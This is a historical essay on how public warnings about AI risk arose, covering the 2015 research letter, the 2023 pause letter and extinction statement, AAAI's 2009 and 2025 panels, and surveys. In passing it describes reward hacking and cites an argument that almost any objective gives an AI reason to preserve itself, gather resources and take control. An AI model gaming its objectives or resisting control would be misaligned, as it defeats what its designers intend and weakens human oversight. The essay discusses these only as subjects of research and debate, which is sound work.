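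### How safety research became respectable

The letter's approach let researchers work on safety without first agreeing about extinction, and it lasted well beyond 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, divided the subject into five technical problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and distributional shift, in which a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. Both problems occur in ordinary products, and a student can write a thesis on either without mentioning superintelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems* with turning the philosophical worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a research agenda.

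Many researchers seem to have done just that. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that no technical research agenda its authors knew of discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They thought that most work relevant to this risk also applied to smaller problems, and that researchers used those problems to explain their work because they were more concrete. Five years after the letter, then, the field's technical programmes still largely left out the fear that had produced it. In a survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a strong majority of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have priority, though many of them may have understood it as making software reliable.

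Acceptance was also slower than the list of signatories suggests. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent" community, despite Russell's and Bostrom's endorsements. It had regular workshops at the main AI conferences but no conference of its own. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the field's more formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, "as AI systems were being adopted in practice", which suggests that the technology was at least part of the reason.

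The older framing continued to put some people off. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found that AI safety is a broad field with long roots in engineering. It argued that treating existential risk as the field's defining concern alienates researchers who do not share that concern. The framing explanation would predict this. The argument is a little unfair to the people who worried about extinction, since they organised the conference and found the money when other engineers did not.

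Those people did not depend entirely on academic approval. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had its own forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. It had a large influence on policy for its size, and its members risked all thinking alike. A young researcher who feared superintelligence could find colleagues, readers and sometimes a salary there, regardless of the AAAI Fellows' views.

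## Warnings since 2022 as a check on the explanations

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By the end of May, AI researchers and company heads had signed two new public warnings. These warnings are a useful check on the explanations, because an explanation based on three cases will nearly always fit those three.

The first warning, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter became news a week later, when Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatories.

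The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence. It says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The non-profit released it on 30 May with the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates and Stuart Russell also signed, as did Ray Kurzweil, whose enthusiasm for intelligent machines had frightened Joy 25 years earlier.

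### What GPT-4 changed

The Future of Life Institute had also organised the 2015 letter, and Musk, Russell and Bart Selman signed both. GPT-4 can explain why the institute called for a halt in March 2023 rather than in, say, 2019, whereas these signatories' support can't, because they had been available for years. The pause letter came out eight days after GPT-4 and called for a pause in training more powerful systems. It cited two papers about GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". This is some of the best support for the capability explanation, since AI improved while the organisation and several of the messengers stayed the same.

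This case shows only that an advance in AI can set off a warning when somebody is ready to organise one. By 2023 the organisations, donors and famous supporters were all in place, and the institute published a letter in little more than a week, whereas the 2009 panel took six months to publish an interim report. The case can't show that ChatGPT would have had the same effect in 2000, when Joy was still looking for an organisation to host the discussion. The closest example of an advance before that support was in place is Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. No wave of concern followed, but Watson could do far less than ChatGPT and few people could try it.

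The number of signatures is also less impressive given that more than 20,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, years before ChatGPT. Government action is a better measure. The laboratories did not pause, but the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (September 2023) listed a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House as effects of the pause letter. The institute was assessing its own letter, though, and politicians could have reacted to ChatGPT without it.

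The same press release gives the letter too much credit when it says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* traces the concern back to a 2014 warning by Hawking, Russell and Tegmark.

Hinton and Bengio had only recently become prominent among those giving warnings, but they had been eminent for years, so their eminence doesn't explain the timing either. It probably does explain how seriously people took the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) largely lists the credentials of the signatories, who include the two most cited computer scientists and the people who wrote the standard textbooks. The organisers also said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. They evidently believed that some researchers kept quiet because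 they didn't know their colleagues agreed with them.

David McAllester's experience fits that belief, since the 2009 panel's report left out his worry. In 2023 he signed the statement, along with five other panel members: Horvitz, Selman, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman. Only three of the six are known to have signed the much milder 2015 letter early on.

Experts still disagreed about the risk in 2023. The warnings that year, like the wave of concern in 2015, did not depend on a consensus. *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (The New York Times, 2023) reported that Yann LeCun, who had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed the warning. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reported that more than 1,300 people had signed a letter in July calling AI a force for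 good and not a threat to humanity.

### A call to stop

The pause was closer to Joy's relinquishment than anything else a prominent group had proposed for AI since 2000. Joy's critics had called his remedy unrealistic, and if the framing explanation were right, a similar request should have lost the new letter its support. It didn't, so the simplest version of the explanation, that researchers will not back a warning that asks anyone to stop work, is wrong.

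The two requests were still very different for people deciding whether to sign. Unlike Joy, the Future of Life Institute specified a threshold for the pause and its length, and it explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that it was not proposing a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use. Only a few companies could afford to train anything larger than GPT-4, so nearly every academic who signed could continue working as usual.

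The pause letter's proposal would also have been easier to enforce than Joy's. His inspectors would have had to search the files of ordinary software companies, whereas the letter proposed tracking large pools of computing power, which are expensive and hard to hide. The letter also cited precedents for a pause, including human cloning and eugenics.

Joy was also at a disadvantage because he wanted people to give up machines that didn't exist and that his critics thought were far off. In 2023, anyone with a web browser could try the kind of machine the letter was about. Some of the hostility to relinquishment may therefore have come from disbelief in the danger, which better wording would not have changed.

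Wording seems to have affected who would sign a warning more than whether anybody noticed it. The 2015 letter was specific about the work it called for but vague about the danger. The extinction statement was blunt about the danger and proposed no remedy, so the head of a laboratory could sign it and carry on training models, as the heads of three leading laboratories did.

A tougher proposal followed in October 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), its signatories, again including Hinton and Bengio, wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Because this prohibition could be permanent, it is closer to relinquishment than the pause was. By August 2026 the proposal had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. However, most of the signatories had no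 research to give up, and AI researchers are harder to persuade.

### AAAI after ChatGPT

AAAI is the only organisation that made formal statements about the future of AI both in 2009 and after ChatGPT, so its statements show how opinion changed within a largely unchanged institution. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, its president-elect and 18 current and past presidents published their own letter. Seven of these 19 had sat on the 2009 panel.

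AAAI's presidents wanted to offer "a balanced perspective". They praised AI's use in cancer screening, weather forecasting and the study of proteins, then listed the dangers: errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, misuse by bad actors and effects on jobs. They asked governments to fund university research on large models and asked companies to give academics access to them. They didn't mention extinction or loss of control, even to dismiss them, and so said less about these risks than the panel had 14 years earlier.

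Yet Selman had already signed the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute listed him third among the letter's prominent supporters, after Bengio and Russell. In May he, Horvitz and Mackworth, who had all signed the presidents' letter, also signed the statement on extinction. A text that 19 people all accept will be milder than some of their individual views. The 2009 report was probably also milder than some panelists' views, though only McAllester's dissent is well documented.

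AAAI's next attempt was much more thorough. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose 24 researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and met in person for a day in January. AAAI published their report in March 2025, with chapters on 17 topics (AAAI, 2025).

| | 2009 panel | 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 | 25, seven of them from 2009, with 15 other contributors |
| Wider opinion | No survey | 475 people answered a survey |
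| Who led on AI risk | McAllester, whose worry the report omitted | Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who set out the argument for worrying |
| Loss of control | "Overall skepticism" | A call for early warning signs |
| Final report | No sign of one | Published in March 2025 |

The seven who served both times were Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Mackworth, Oren Etzioni, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. Etzioni had earlier counted Russell's survey answer as evidence that experts weren't worried, and the two were now on a panel together.

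In their chapter on ethics and safety, Conitzer and Russell quoted Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". They argued that giving a machine the wrong objective is dangerous, and that almost any objective gives it a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The 2009 report contains nothing so direct. But the chapter does not show that all 25 members held this view, since Russell had been making this argument for a decade.

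The chapter also explains why AI researchers had avoided the subject. Their field had gone through several "winters", when it lost funding and respect because researchers had promised too much. They learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did it instead. If that is right, the 2009 panellists were cautious by professional habit as well as doubtful about the evidence. Conitzer and Russell thought that, after recent advances, some of the old speculation was no longer futuristic, and they cited the pause letter as a sign that leading academics were breaking the habit.

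### What AAAI's survey found

About two thirds of the 475 survey respondents worked in universities, and a fifth were students. Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. The published percentages suggest that about 160 of them answered the questions on ethics and safety, presumably people more interested in the subject than most.

Seventy-five percent of this group chose misinformation as among the most pressing ethical challenges, 59 percent chose privacy and 49 percent chose responsibility. These are close to the concerns that the 2009 panel thought deserved more attention than runaway machines. The summary of their answers gives no figure for loss of control. Fifty-six percent wanted better coordination between researchers who study immediate harms and those who study long-term dangers.

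Other questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Van der Weij noted on a discussion forum that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 percent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The respondents answered before much of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and might be less doubtful about current methods now.

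Most of AAAI's respondents disagreed with the signatories of the superintelligence statement about a halt. The Decoder reports that 70 percent opposed halting AGI research for as long as AGI could not be fully controlled, although 82 percent wanted AGI under public control. Some thought a halt would be unenforceable, as Joy's critics had, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. The other 30 percent did not oppose a halt. Nobody surveyed AI researchers about relinquishment in 2000, so there is no way to tell how much support it has gained.

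AAAI had let the subject lapse after 2009, but it returned to it once its members were using the technology every day, and this time it also followed up on its report. In December 2025, Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos discussed AGI in the first of a series of video panels based on the report (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). Rossi had thanked AAAI's office staff for running the survey and supporting the study, help that Horvitz's panel seems to have lacked.

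### Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, studied GPT-4 through the company's early access in August 2022, three months before the public had ChatGPT. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024), he recalls that its behaviour made him seek permission to show the confidential model to experts in other fields. He was reacting to the system itself, before there was any public alarm to join. However, he wrote the account two years later, and the resulting project was a collection of essays on how AI could help people flourish.

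It is hard to say how far Horvitz's opinion of AI risk has changed. In 2015 he said he didn't think people would lose control of AI, and in 2023 he signed a statement about extinction. But the risks he lists in the 2024 essay are to information, biosecurity, fairness, reliability, privacy and security, and he doesn't mention machines escaping control. That April, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Now, Later, and Lasting* that the next several decades might be "a turning point for humanity", comparable to the industrial revolution. Two of his three co-authors, McIlraith and Stone, had also been on the 2009 panel. Horvitz clearly expects larger effects from AI than the panel did, though not necessarily a catastrophe.

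Selman moved furthest, from co-chairing the 2009 panel, which saw no urgency, to signing a call to stop training the largest models. His explanation has stayed much the same as the one he gave the Puerto Rico conference in 2015. In *The State of AI*, his slides for a talk in May 2024, he dated the transformation of the field to about 2012 and described "an incredible acceleration of progress" since then (Selman, 2024).

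Dietterich signed the presidents' letter and joined the 2025 panel, but he is not among the several hundred names at the top of the extinction statement. The three men saw much the same advances but ended up with different levels of concern, so progress in AI does not determine how worried an expert will be.

### Harm, public opinion and campaigning

Actual harm may also cause concern, but the three earlier moments could not test this because AI had done so little damage. By 2025 Conitzer and Russell could cite swindlers who used AI to change their faces during live video calls with victims, a trick similar to that of the impersonating phone virus the 2009 panel had imagined, and a bomber who used ChatGPT to help plan an attack. But the news stories they cite date from 2024 and 2025, after the letters of 2023, so these harms can't have prompted the letters, though they may have helped to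 keep the worry alive.

The public was already uneasy in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a national survey by the Sentience Institute in which 49 percent of Americans thought AI development was too fast and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll, taken before the extinction statement existed, in which 61 percent believed AI threatened humanity's future. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent said work on superhuman AI should stop until it is proven safe, or stop permanently. The questions differed too much for these polls to show a trend.

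People may also be reacting to what AI appears able to do. In AAAI's survey, according to Mezha.Media, 79 percent agreed that the public has unrealistic ideas of AI's abilities. The capability explanation can still account for public opinion, since a fluent chatbot will impress people whatever its limits, but it explains expert opinion less well, because experts know those limits.

Campaigners supplied much of this evidence. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, hosted the superintelligence statement and published the 2025 poll that supported it. The institute has also changed its message. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it lists among its open letters for March 2026, is about machines replacing people in ever more roles and power passing to unaccountable institutions. Trade unions and churches can share those worries more easily than a fear of superintelligence, and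 the worries do not depend on a forecast about 2030.
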